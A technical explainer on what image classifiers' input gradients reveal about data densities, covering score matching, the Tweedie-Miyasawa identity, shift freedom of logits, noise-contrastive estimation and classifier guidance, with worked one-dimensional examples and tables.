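# What a Classifier's Input Gradients Reveal About Its Learned Data Distribution

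## Input gradients, data densities and denoising

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as horse, zebra and teapot. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it gives the right label a high probability on a large set of labelled images. Training does not require the network to estimate how common an image is, or to tell a photograph from random noise.

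The classifier's output is a differentiable function of the pixels, so one can compute how much it would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter. These derivatives, one per pixel value, make up the input gradient. Researchers have long drawn it as a map of the pixels that matter to a decision. One can also use it to keep raising the probability of a chosen label, by repeatedly nudging the image in the direction of the gradient and recomputing the gradient after each step.

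With some classifiers this turns noise into a recognisable picture. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) did this using a ResNet-50, a standard image network, without any generative training. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian to the training images and drew a random seed from it. They then changed the seed step by step to lower the network's loss for that class, keeping it within a fixed distance of its starting point. The resulting images, 224 pixels on a side, show recognisable features of the thousand classes in the ImageNet collection, although the network labels only 45% of ImageNet images correctly.

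These pictures scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is high when a second classifier labels the generated images confidently. BigGAN, a model built to generate images, scored 233. The pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their Inception Score is high because the metric rewards confident predictions and their images are in effect adversarial examples, inputs optimised to sway a classifier. So the pictures have features of their class but do not vary in the way photographs do.

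The classifier also has to be robust, meaning that small changes to the input hardly change its output. Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier trained for this by replacing each image with the nearby version that has the highest loss. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure changes the image in ways that *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes as imperceptible and meaningless.

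Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated coherent images from CLIP models, which match images to text instead of choosing from a list of labels, without first making the models robust. Adjusting the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. They then wrote the image as a sum of layers, from 1×1 up to 224×224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once while applying random shifts and adding noise. Coherent scenes appeared after 100 steps. The gradients of these networks evidently hold information about what, for example, a volcano looks like. But the scenes depended on a hand-built preference for coarse structure, so some of their naturalness comes from the method and not from the network.

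One would expect a model of how images are distributed to have gradients that lead from noise to plausible images, but a classifier is not intended to be such a model. For denoisers, which are networks that estimate a clean input from a noisy one, this behaviour has an exact explanation in terms of the gradient of a log density.

### Logits, probabilities and their gradients

Write x for the input and number the classes 1 to C. The network's last layer produces one number per class, f_1(x) to f_C(x). These are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

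p(i|x) = exp(f_i(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))]

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label. The loss is zero when the classifier gives the correct label probability one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu explain in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) that the expected loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the randomness of the labels, which no classifier can reduce. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, which is zero only when they agree. A classifier that reached the minimum would therefore output the true p(y|x). The input density, p(x), only determines how much each x counts in the average.

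Two different derivatives go by the name of input gradient, and it pays to keep them apart. The logit gradient, ∇f_i(x), is the derivative of a single logit with respect to the input. The label gradient, ∇ log p(i|x), is the derivative of the log probability that the classifier gives to a label. Differentiating the softmax links them:

∇ log p(i|x) = ∇f_i(x) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇f_j(x)

The label gradient is thus a class's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. The label and logit gradients can differ greatly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of x to every logit changes every logit gradient but no class probability. Many popular methods for mapping important pixels still use the logit gradient. The label gradient is unchanged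 by such an addition, but it can be unreliable for another reason. Sahu and colleagues construct classifiers whose loss is very close to the minimum but whose label gradients are badly wrong. This is possible because two functions can be close in value even when one of them has small, rapid oscillations that change its gradient.

### Densities and scores

A probability density p(x) gives each point of the input space a non-negative number, and its integral over a region is the probability that a random input falls there. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and almost all points in that space look like static. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, give a simple reason to think that photographs lie on or near surfaces of much lower dimension. A photograph still looks natural after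 a slight shift, a rotation, a stretch or a change in brightness, so each photograph has a small set of neighbours that also look natural.

The score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x). It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and its length is the relative rate of that rise. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the score is (μ − x)/v, which points toward the mean and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Statisticians usually use "score" for a derivative with respect to a parameter. Here it means the gradient with respect to the data x, as in Hyvärinen's *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (2005).

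Hyvärinen worked with the score because it needs no normalising constant. A flexible non-negative function q(x), such as the exponential of a neural network's output, is easy to write down. To turn it into a density, one divides by its integral over the whole space, Z, so that p(x) = q(x)/Z. In more than a couple of dimensions, that integral is practically impossible to compute. But log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z, and Z does not depend on x, so ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log q(x), which gives the direction in which the density increases fastest without requiring the density's value.

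Srinivas and Fleuret, building on earlier work by Bridle and by Grathwohl and colleagues, treat the exponentiated logit exp(f_i(x)) as an unnormalised joint density of the input x and the class i. Applying Bayes' rule to this joint density gives the softmax. Every softmax classifier therefore has an implied density over inputs, and the logit gradient of a class is the score of the implied density for that class. Because this density exists by definition, it may have little to do with real images. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that it does tend to match the real density, and that this is why the input gradients of ordinary networks look as structured as they do.

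### The best denoiser computes a score

A noisy input is x = x₀ + σε, where x₀ is a clean input, σ is the noise level, and ε is standard Gaussian noise, independent across coordinates. A denoiser estimates x₀ from x. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the posterior mean E[x₀|x], which is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced x, weighted by their probability given x.

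Noisy inputs have a density of their own, p_σ(x), which is a blurred copy of the clean density:

p_σ(x) = ∫ g(x − x₀) p(x₀) dx₀

Here g is the Gaussian density of the noise. The derivative of g(x − x₀) with respect to x is g(x − x₀) times (x₀ − x)/σ², so

∇p_σ(x) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x₀ − x) g(x − x₀) p(x₀) dx₀

Now divide both sides by p_σ(x). The left side becomes ∇ log p_σ(x). On the right, g(x − x₀) p(x₀) / p_σ(x) is by Bayes' rule the density of x₀ given x, and the integral turns into the average of x₀ − x under that density. Hence

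∇ log p_σ(x) = (E[x₀|x] − x) / σ²

This is the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity. The correction that the best denoiser makes to a noisy input, divided by the noise variance, is the score of the noisy data. The derivation follows Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, who credit the Gaussian case to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, trace the idea back to Robbins in 1956 and also state the version for a single class. If the denoiser receives the label y along with x, its correction gives the score of the noisy inputs of that class:

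∇ log p_σ(x|y) = (E[x₀|x, y] − x) / σ²

The identity is exact at every noise level, whatever the shape of the clean density. But it applies to p_σ rather than p, so a denoiser always gives the score of blurred data, and the blur matters more as σ grows.

One can use the identity without knowing the clean density. Geneticists use it to correct the estimated effects of gene variants for selection bias. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how they estimate the density of many noisy measurements and calculate the posterior mean from its slope, without knowing how the true effects are distributed. Image modelling uses the identity in the other direction, to get the score from a denoiser. Nobody can write down the density of noisy photographs, but a good denoiser is fairly easy to train because one can make unlimited training pairs by adding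 noise to photographs.

### Learning a score from examples

Hyvärinen had arrived at the problem of learning scores from another side. Given a family of models known only up to Z, he proposed to choose the one whose score s(x) is closest to the score of the data, on average over the data:

J = ½ E‖s(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖²

This is the score matching objective. It looks useless at first, because nobody knows ∇ log p(x). Expand the square, though, and the unknown score appears in only two places. Its own squared length does not depend on the model, so one can ignore it. The product E[s(x)·∇ log p(x)] equals the integral of s(x)·∇p(x), and integration by parts turns that into minus the average divergence of s. This leaves

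J = E[ Σ_i ( ∂s_i/∂x_i + ½ s_i² ) ] + constant

which contains only the model's derivatives, averaged over the data points. The squared slopes are smallest when the model's density is flat at the data. The derivatives of the slopes are most negative when the data sit on sharp peaks. For a Gaussian model the two pulls balance exactly at the sample mean and the sample covariance, the same answer that maximum likelihood gives. More generally, Hyvärinen proves that if the family contains the true density, and under some regularity conditions, the minimum lies at the true density.

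For images this form is expensive. The derivatives of s are second derivatives of the log density, and as Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, notes, computing them takes one backward pass through the network for every input dimension. There is a deeper difficulty as well: real images have whole-number pixel values and fill only a thin part of the space, so the clean data may not have a well-defined score at all. Noise cures both problems. In 2011 Pascal Vincent showed that one can corrupt each clean input to x₀ + σε and fit the model's score to −ε/σ, the score of the noise alone:

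½ E‖s(x₀ + σε) + ε/σ‖²

This works because a least-squares fit learns the average of its targets, even though each target −ε/σ depends on the particular noise drawn. The average of −ε/σ over all the clean inputs that could have produced x is (E[x₀|x] − x)/σ², which is the score of the noisy data by the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity. If the model's score is written as (D(x) − x)/σ² for some function D, the loss becomes the average of ‖D(x) − x₀‖² divided by 2σ⁴. Up to a constant factor, this is the error of D as a denoiser, so denoising score matching is equivalent to training a denoiser. Vincent's result covered one particular form of denoising autoencoder (a network that reconstructs an input from a corrupted copy), and *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) extended it to a much larger family.

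When σ is small, the blurred density stays close to the real one, but few noisy examples fall far from the data, so the model has little to learn from there. Diffusion models, which generate images from noise by repeated denoising, address this by learning the score at many noise levels.

A trained denoiser therefore carries a Bayesian prior over its inputs, which is a distribution over clean inputs before one has seen the noisy one. The best correction at a point x depends only on that distribution and the noise level, so a network that removes noise well must encode a lot about which images are probable, even though nobody specified a density. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli used this prior to generate images. They took a network trained only to remove noise, started from random pixels, and repeatedly applied a fraction of the network's correction plus a little fresh noise. With small changes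 to the procedure, the same network filled in missing regions and sharpened blurred pictures without further training. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) still builds on their formulation.

A real denoiser only approximates the best one. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli remark that its prior reflects the network's architecture and optimisation as well as the training images. A perfect fit to a finite training set would be undesirable because, as Pham points out, a diffusion model with the exact score of its training examples can reproduce only those examples. A denoising network's corrections also need not be the gradient of any function, and Thiry and Guth note that those of trained denoisers are only approximately so. A classifier has an advantage here, since its input gradient is by construction the gradient of a single number.

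Langevin sampling uses the score to generate samples. It starts from an arbitrary point x and repeatedly adds (η/2)∇ log p(x) + √η ε, where η is the step size and ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The score moves the point towards denser regions. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the end point converges to p as the steps become smaller and more numerous. Without the noise, the point climbs to a nearby peak of the density and stays there. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that the common method of visualising a class by changing an image to maximise the class's logit amounts to this noiseless climb on the implied density. Santurkar and colleagues also climbed without noise, but they followed the label gradient and had to start from random seeds to get any variety.

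### A one-dimensional example

We can work out all of these quantities by hand when the input is a single number. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, and the clean inputs of each follow a Gaussian with variance 1. The mean is +2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative class. We then add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent Gaussians add, so each noisy class is still a Gaussian with the same mean, but its variance is now 2.

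The score of the noisy positive class is therefore (2 − x)/2, which is 1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 3. By the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity with σ² = 1, the denoised estimate is the noisy input plus the score, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 2.5 at x = 3. The same values follow without the identity, because the clean inputs and the noise have equal variance, so the best guess is halfway between the observation and the class mean of 2.

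| Noisy input x | Score of the positive class | Denoised estimate, given the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

A denoiser for the positive class moves an input at 3 back towards 2, because positive inputs become rarer beyond 2. Moving it back would not help with labelling, because the further right an input lies, the more certain it is to be positive. At x = 10 the positive label is more certain than at x = 3, even though the density of the noisy positive class is about seven million times lower.

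### Spurious features and the question for classifiers

A practical reason to care whether a classifier's gradients reflect the data is misgeneralization, which is systematic error on new data by a model that did well on data like its training set. Suppose that nearly all the horses in a training set stand on green pasture and nearly all the zebras on dry yellow grass. The colour of the ground then predicts the label but is not part of what "zebra" means, so it is a spurious feature. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut. A network that uses this shortcut will do well on more photographs from the same collection but will label a zebra in a green zoo enclosure a horse.

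Santurkar and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained classifiers only on horses and zebras, to turn pictures of one animal into pictures of the other. They warn that a model trained on such a simple task may rely on backgrounds instead of the animals. They report that this happened with one type of robust classifier, whose gradients then gave no meaningful translation. If a classifier's gradients behaved like a score, one could use them to draw samples and check for yellow grass before the classifier was shown a zebra in a zoo.

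The best denoiser's correction at every point gives the score of the data density blurred by noise of a known size. Langevin sampling along that score draws from the same blurred density. Which of these properties does a classifier share?

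## What the logits do and do not fix about the data distribution

A classifier's implied density comes from treating exp(f_i(x)) as proportional to p(x|i) p(i), where p(x|i) is the density of inputs in class i and p(i) is the share of inputs in that class. *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (Bridle, 1990) recommended the softmax as the last stage of a classifying network and described networks whose logits are log densities by design. In one of them, each logit is minus the squared distance from the input to a class mean, which is the log density of a Gaussian up to constants.

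Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, applied the reading to any softmax classifier, whatever its architecture. They sum over the classes to get a density of inputs:

p(x) = Σ_i exp(f_i(x)) / Z

The log density of x is therefore the log-sum-exp of the logits, log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)), minus the constant log Z. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For example, it is 10.0003 for logits of 10 and 2. So an input has a high implied density when at least one of its logits is large.

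The logit gradient is the score of a single class under this reading. The score of the inputs as a whole is the gradient of the log-sum-exp, which works out as Σ_j p(j|x) ∇f_j(x). This is the same weighted average that one subtracts from a logit gradient to get the label gradient. Hence

∇ log p(i|x) = ∇ log p(x|i) − ∇ log p(x)

The label gradient is the score of the class minus the score of all the data.

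### Shift freedom

The trouble with this reading is the one that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out: adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the classifier as it was. The proof takes one line:

exp(f_i(x) + g(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) + g(x)) = e^g(x) exp(f_i(x)) / [e^g(x) Σ_j exp(f_j(x))] = p(i|x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through these probabilities, so it stays the same on any data. The label gradient does not change either, because its ∇g terms cancel when weighted by probabilities that sum to one. But every logit gradient changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, and the implied density of x is multiplied by exp(g(x)).

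A classifier's implied density can be changed to any positive density q(x) without changing its label probabilities. If the function g(x) added to every logit is log q(x) minus the log-sum-exp of the original logits, the new logits are log q(x) + log p(i|x), and their exponentials sum to q(x). A classifier of horses and zebras could therefore have an implied density that peaks on teapots or static and still label every photograph the same way. If g(x) is minus the log-sum-exp, the new logits are the log probabilities, so the implied density is flat and the logit gradient equals the label gradient.

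Grathwohl and colleagues used this "extra degree of freedom" by adding a training term that fits the density to the data. Srinivas and Fleuret, who discuss classifiers trained in the ordinary way, conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". The two papers agree on the mathematics. The question for an ordinary classifier is whether anything in its training selects a good g.

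The cross-entropy loss does not fix a shift common to all the logits. In most networks the last layer computes each logit as f_i(x) = w_i·h(x) + b_i, where h(x) is a list of features from the earlier layers and w_i and b_i are the weights and bias of class i. Adding the same vector to every w_i shifts all the logits equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient of the loss has no component in that direction. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives from this a conservation law that the sum of the class weights keeps its starting value throughout training under gradient descent with very small steps. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) makes the same point about their mean, assuming ideal arithmetic. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) adds that the loss has no curvature along a common shift of the logits, so second derivatives would not help an optimiser determine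 the shift either.

The mean of the class weights therefore keeps its random initial value unless something other than the loss changes it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the mean towards zero. The mean is already small at initialisation, because the mean of 1,000 independent random vectors is about 32 times shorter than a typical one of them. The features h(x) change during training, and the average logit changes with them, but only as a side effect of learning to separate the classes.

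Suppose the average logit is exactly zero at every input. Each logit is log p(i|x) plus the log-sum-exp, so averaging over the C classes gives

log p(x) = −(1/C) Σ_j log p(j|x) + constant

The implied density then depends only on the class probabilities. It is high wherever the classifier assigns very low probability to most classes, whether or not the input resembles anything in the training set. Real networks only approximate this case, but it shows what kind of density to expect if nothing else shapes the average logit.

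Srinivas and Fleuret tested the implied density by comparing images with noisy copies of themselves. The ratio of the densities at two inputs does not involve Z, so they could compute it as exp(f_i(x + η) − f_i(x)), where η is Gaussian noise. They used an 18-layer ResNet that labels 78% of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On average over the dataset, the network gave the noisy copies a higher density than the real images, which is the opposite of what a density of photographs should do. The test covers only random directions, so the match might be better along the directions in which photographs vary. But the result rules out treating the logits of an ordinary network as log densities without further checks.

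The same ratio appears in a popular test of pixel maps. The tester deletes the pixels that a map marks as unimportant and records how far the logit falls. Under the density interpretation, that fall is the log ratio of the implied densities before and after the deletion. Part of it can come from g, which does not affect any decision. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording the change in the class probabilities or the accuracy instead.

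### What the class probabilities fix

Differences between logits are immune to the shift, because g cancels. Suppose that a classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Then for any two classes i and j, Bayes' rule gives

f_i(x) − f_j(x) = log p(x|i) − log p(x|j) + log [p(i)/p(j)]

where the densities on the right are now the true ones. The last term does not depend on x, so

∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x) = ∇ log p(x|i) − ∇ log p(x|j)

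A perfect classifier fixes the difference between the true scores of any two classes. It also fixes the label gradient, which is the true score of a class minus the true score of all the data. It leaves only the density p(x) undetermined. Adding ∇ log p(x) to the label gradient of any class would give that class's true score.

With 1,000 classes, the classifier fixes 999 independent differences and leaves one function undetermined. That function contains everything the classes have in common. For example, all photographs have edges, smooth surfaces and consistent lighting, and none of them looks like static. A classifier doesn't need to learn any of this to tell a horse from a zebra. In their joint model of images and labels, Thiry and Guth add a separate term for the missing function. They compute the class logits from a network's features h(x) in the usual way, normalise them, and add −½(w·h(x))²,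 where w is an extra vector of weights. This extra term is the log density of the noisy images, up to a constant, and they train it by denoising.

### The two-class example again

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the two noisy classes are equally common Gaussians with means ±2 and variance 2. Multiplying out the squares gives the true log densities, up to a shared constant:

log p(x|+) = −(x − 2)²/4 = x − x²/4 − 1

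log p(x|−) = −(x + 2)²/4 = −x − x²/4 − 1

The terms −x²/4 and −1 appear in both log densities, so they cancel in the softmax. A classifier with logits +x and −x therefore gives the correct probability for each class at every x, and no classifier can have a lower expected loss. Recovering the true log densities, up to a constant, requires adding g(x) = −x²/4 to both logits, but the labels contain no information about this term.

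| Input x | Gradient of the bare logit +x | True score of the positive class | Label gradient | True score of all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.005 | −0.505 |
| 10 | 1 | −4 | 0.000000004 | −4 |

At x = 0 the bare logit gradient is correct only because the slope of −x²/4 is zero there. At x = 3 it has the wrong sign. Using it in the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity with σ² = 1 would "denoise" an input of 3 to 4, when the best estimate is 2.5, and an input of 10 to 11, when the best estimate is 6. The label gradient is correct in every row but is almost zero once the label is certain. From x = 3 outwards, nearly the whole class score comes from the score of the data, which the classifier lacks.

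A different g can produce a density that looks sensible but is wrong. The logits +x and −x give the right probabilities for two Gaussians with means +m and −m whenever their variance also equals m, such as means of ±1 with variance 1, ±2 with variance 2, or ±100 with variance 100. A classifier built from Gaussians with a fixed variance of 1 and trained on the example's data would reach the lowest possible loss with its means at ±1 instead of ±2. Bridle had noticed that, for two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, a model that wrongly assumes round Gaussians with unit variance can still get the class probabilities right, although its means may be far from those of the data.

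He also saw this happen with real measurements, using a network with one Gaussian mean per class to sort vowels into ten classes by two numbers derived from their resonant frequencies. With each mean at the average of its class, the network classified 68% of unseen examples correctly. Training it to discriminate between the classes moved the means away from those averages and raised the figure to 78%. For Gaussians of a fixed size, the class averages are the maximum-likelihood means, so the training that improved classification also made the model a worse description of the inputs.

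### What a coherent prior requires

A denoiser's corrections amount to a Bayesian prior because they all come from a single distribution of clean inputs. A field of gradients must meet four conditions to amount to one too.

1. The field is the gradient of one function. A classifier meets this condition automatically, unlike a trained denoiser.
2. One can normalise the density, which means that its integral over the input space is finite. Nothing in a classifier ensures this. The logits +x and −x imply a density proportional to e^x + e^(−x), which is lowest at the boundary between the classes and grows without limit on both sides.
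3. The fields at different noise levels belong to the same data. The density at each noise level has to be the clean density blurred by that amount of noise. Equivalently, its rate of change with σ² has to equal half the sum of its second derivatives. An ordinary classifier has only one field and no noise level. One trained at several noise levels has a free function g at each of them.
4. The density matches the real data. Shift freedom means that even perfect class probabilities do not ensure this.

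The condition on noise levels is easy to overlook, because a classifier can break it even when each of its fields looks valid by itself. In the running example, the correct logits are ±2x without noise and ±x at σ = 1. Adding −x²/4 at both levels gives the true densities at σ = 1, but without noise it gives Gaussians with means ±4 and variance 2. The densities at both levels are proper and yield exactly the right class probabilities. Yet they cannot describe the same data, because zero-mean noise does not move a class mean from 4 to 2, and it increases the variance instead of leaving it at 2. The correct term at zero noise is −x²/2.

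### Classifying data against a known distribution

Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so the logits can't determine the class densities when none of them is known. If the experimenter chooses the distribution of one class, the differences between logits are enough to recover the others.

We can add a third, equally common class to the example, with samples drawn from a known Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Its log density is −x²/4, up to the same constant as before. A perfect classifier of the three classes might have the logits x − 1, −x − 1 and 0, or these with the same function g(x) added to each. Subtracting the third logit from the first removes g and leaves x − 1, the log ratio of the positive class's density to the third's. Adding the third class's log density gives x − x²/4 − 1, which is the true log density of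 the positive class, up to the same constant. Its slope at x = 3 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the correct value.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen made this into a general method in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). They mix the data with artificial noise from a known density and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's logit is the model's log density minus the noise's log density, plus a constant if the two samples differ in size. They prove that, with unlimited data, the training objective has its only maximum where the model's log density equals that of the data, so the model's density integrates to one without a constraint. Maximum likelihood cannot do this for an unnormalised model, because adding a larger constant to the log density always raises the likelihood.

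The proof requires noise everywhere that there is data. Noise confined to the negative numbers, for example, can't be used to learn a density on the positive ones. With finite samples, it also helps if the noise resembles the data, because a classifier can easily separate very different distributions without learning much about either. In the ideal case where the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model is already normalised, the method's squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood when there is as much noise as data, and 1.1 times when there is ten times as much noise.

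When both distributions are unknown, the classifier gives only the ratio of their densities, which is sometimes enough. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's samples from those of the sampler being trained, at each noise level, and uses its logit as the log ratio of the two densities. This ratio shows where the sampler's distribution differs from the expert's.

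Dai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CINDES*, draw one fake sample for each real one, uniformly from the region where the data lie, and train a network by cross-entropy to tell real from fake. When the region is a cube with sides of length one, the uniform density is one everywhere, so the ideal logit is the log density of the data. They show that the squared error of the estimated density is, with high probability, at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error of the best approximation to the log density that a network of that size can make. The second is roughly (NL)² log(n)/n, for n samples and a network of width N and depth L. A larger network lowers the first term and raises the second.

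Dai and colleagues then compute the scores at all noise levels by blurring this one estimated density, so the scores all describe the same data, apart from sampling error. The estimate may not integrate to exactly one, but they can correct this by averaging it over uniform draws. The theorem assumes that the density is bounded away from zero throughout the region. They expect a truncation argument to relax this assumption, but photographs are an extreme case because nearly every point in pixel space looks like static.

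Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, explain that photographs are so easy to tell from noise that the classifier becomes almost perfectly accurate before it has learned much about images, after which its weights practically stop changing. In 2020, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann tried to avoid this with a chain of intermediate distributions between data and noise, training one classifier for each neighbouring pair and multiplying the resulting ratios. This worked for handwritten digits but not for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The product is accurate only if all the classifiers are accurate at the same input, but each had seen only inputs from its own part of the chain, and their small errors add up.

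Yadin and colleagues instead train a single classifier to name the noise level of an image. The classes run from t = 0, a clean image, to t = T + 1, pure Gaussian noise. In between, they shrink the image as they add noise, so that its overall variance stays about the same. The density of the last class is known, so the argument from the three-class example applies. With equally common noise levels,

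log p_t(x) = f_t(x) − f_(T+1)(x) + log N(x; 0, I)

where p_t is the density of images at noise level t and N(x; 0, I) is the standard Gaussian density. Setting t = 0 gives the density of clean images. Differentiating gives the score at level t, which is ∇f_t(x) − ∇f_(T+1)(x) − x, and the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity converts that into the best denoiser. In theory, then, a perfect classifier of noise levels meets all the conditions for a coherent prior, although nobody has told it what any of the images show.

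In practice, cross-entropy alone was not enough. Yadin and colleagues trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss, with a denoising loss on its gradient, and with both. The last column of their results below gives the negative log-likelihood of test images in bits per dimension. Lower values are better in every column except accuracy. Accuracy is low throughout because there are about a thousand noise levels and adjacent ones are hard to tell apart.

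| Training loss | Accuracy in naming the noise level | Denoising error | Fréchet Inception Distance | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.97% | 0.225 | 329 | 8.27 |
| Denoising | 0% | 0.028 | 7.65 | 9.32 |
| Both | 8.34% | 0.028 | 7.56 | 3.38 |

With both losses, the classifier generated images about as well as a standard diffusion model of similar architecture, which scored 7.19 on the Fréchet distance with the same sampler. A different noise schedule improved the likelihood to 2.89 bits, the best result at the time for a method that needs only one pass through the network.

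The denoising loss alone does not fully determine the logits, a gap similar to shift freedom. Adding a different constant to each noise level's logit does not change any gradient with respect to x. The network then denoises just as well, but its densities are off by unknown factors.

The failure of cross-entropy is more surprising, since that loss is sufficient in theory. Yadin and colleagues found that the logits were accurate close to the true noise level and much too high far from it. A likely reason is that distant levels have tiny probabilities even when their logits are much too high, so these errors barely affect the loss. But the formula for the density compares level t with pure noise, which for a nearly clean image is at the far end of the scale, where the logits are least reliable.

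## Classifiers trained on noisy inputs: the gradient as a difference of two denoisers

A classifier of noise levels can recover a score because one of its classes has a known density. A classifier of horses and zebras has no such class, but if it is trained on noisy images, its label gradient can still be interpreted exactly in terms of denoising.

Suppose that we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every training image and keep the labels. A classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on these images outputs p_σ(y|x), the true probability of label y given the noisy input x. As for any ideal classifier, Bayes' rule makes its label gradient the score of the class minus the score of all the data, here for noisy inputs:

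∇ log p_σ(y|x) = ∇ log p_σ(x|y) − ∇ log p_σ(x)

By the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity, the score of the class is (E[x₀|x, y] − x)/σ² and the score of all the data is (E[x₀|x] − x)/σ². The noisy input x cancels, which leaves

∇ log p_σ(y|x) = (E[x₀|x, y] − E[x₀|x]) / σ²

The label gradient is therefore the extra detail that the best denoiser adds when given the class, divided by the noise variance. If a noisy photograph shows an animal with faint bands, the denoiser sharpens the bands into stripes when given the label "zebra", and the gradient for that label consists of the added stripes. Thiry and Guth propose the identity as a new interpretation of adversarial gradients, which an attacker follows to change a classifier's decision.

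The estimate without the label is the average of the estimates for each class, weighted by the class probabilities given x. When one label is nearly certain, the estimate given that label almost equals this average, so the classifier's gradient for that label is close to zero.

The difference can be tiny in practice. Thiry and Guth trained one network to classify and denoise, then used it to denoise a small photograph with and without its label. They magnified the difference between the two results 500 times to make it visible. The noise level was 50, for pixel values from 0 to 255, but they had trained the network as a classifier only on noise levels up to 20, so an ideal denoiser's two results might have differed more.

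### The identity in the two-class example

In the running example with σ = 1, the best estimate is (x + 2)/2 for the positive class and (x − 2)/2 for the negative class. These estimates differ by 2 at every x, so the label gradient of the positive class is twice the probability of the negative label, 2p(−|x).

| Noisy input x | Estimate given the positive class | Estimate without the class | Label gradient | Score of the positive class |
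|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.5 | −2.495 | 1.995 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.495 | 0.005 | −0.5 |

At x = 3 the class score points back towards the mean of 2, while the label gradient is small and points away from it. Since 2p(−|x) is positive everywhere, an input that follows the label gradient keeps moving to the right, more and more slowly. Adding Langevin noise does not help, because the label gradient is the score of a "density" proportional to p(+|x), which is close to one for all large x and so has an infinite integral.

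The label gradient separates the classes, but it does not by itself pull inputs back towards the data.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model trained without labels provides the score of all the data, which the classifier lacks. Dhariwal and Nichol combined the two networks in a method called classifier guidance (*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, 2021). They trained a classifier on noisy images, with the noise level as an extra input, and used its label gradient to steer the diffusion model towards a chosen class.

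At each step, the diffusion network gives a Gaussian distribution for a slightly less noisy image, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Classifier guidance moves the mean to μ + sΣ∇ log p_σ(y|x), where the user chooses the scale s, and draws the next image from the shifted Gaussian. The shift is accurate if the classifier's log probability is nearly linear across the width of the Gaussian, which is true when the steps are small.

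With exact networks and s = 1, the two gradients add up to the score of the class. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a larger s typically makes the images fit the class better but vary less. Ho and Salimans (2022) note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a standard pre-trained classifier generally cannot be used, because the classifier has to learn from noisy images. This follows from the identity, since the two scores combine correctly only if they belong to data with the same amount of noise.

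In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) used two different classifiers to guide the same diffusion model from the same starting noise, and the samples took very different paths. The data were one-dimensional and came from two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and +1. With a linear classifier and a guidance scale of 1, a substantial share of the samples for one class ended up in the other. Larger scales pushed the paths further from the decision boundary, as one would expect from a gradient that separates classes.

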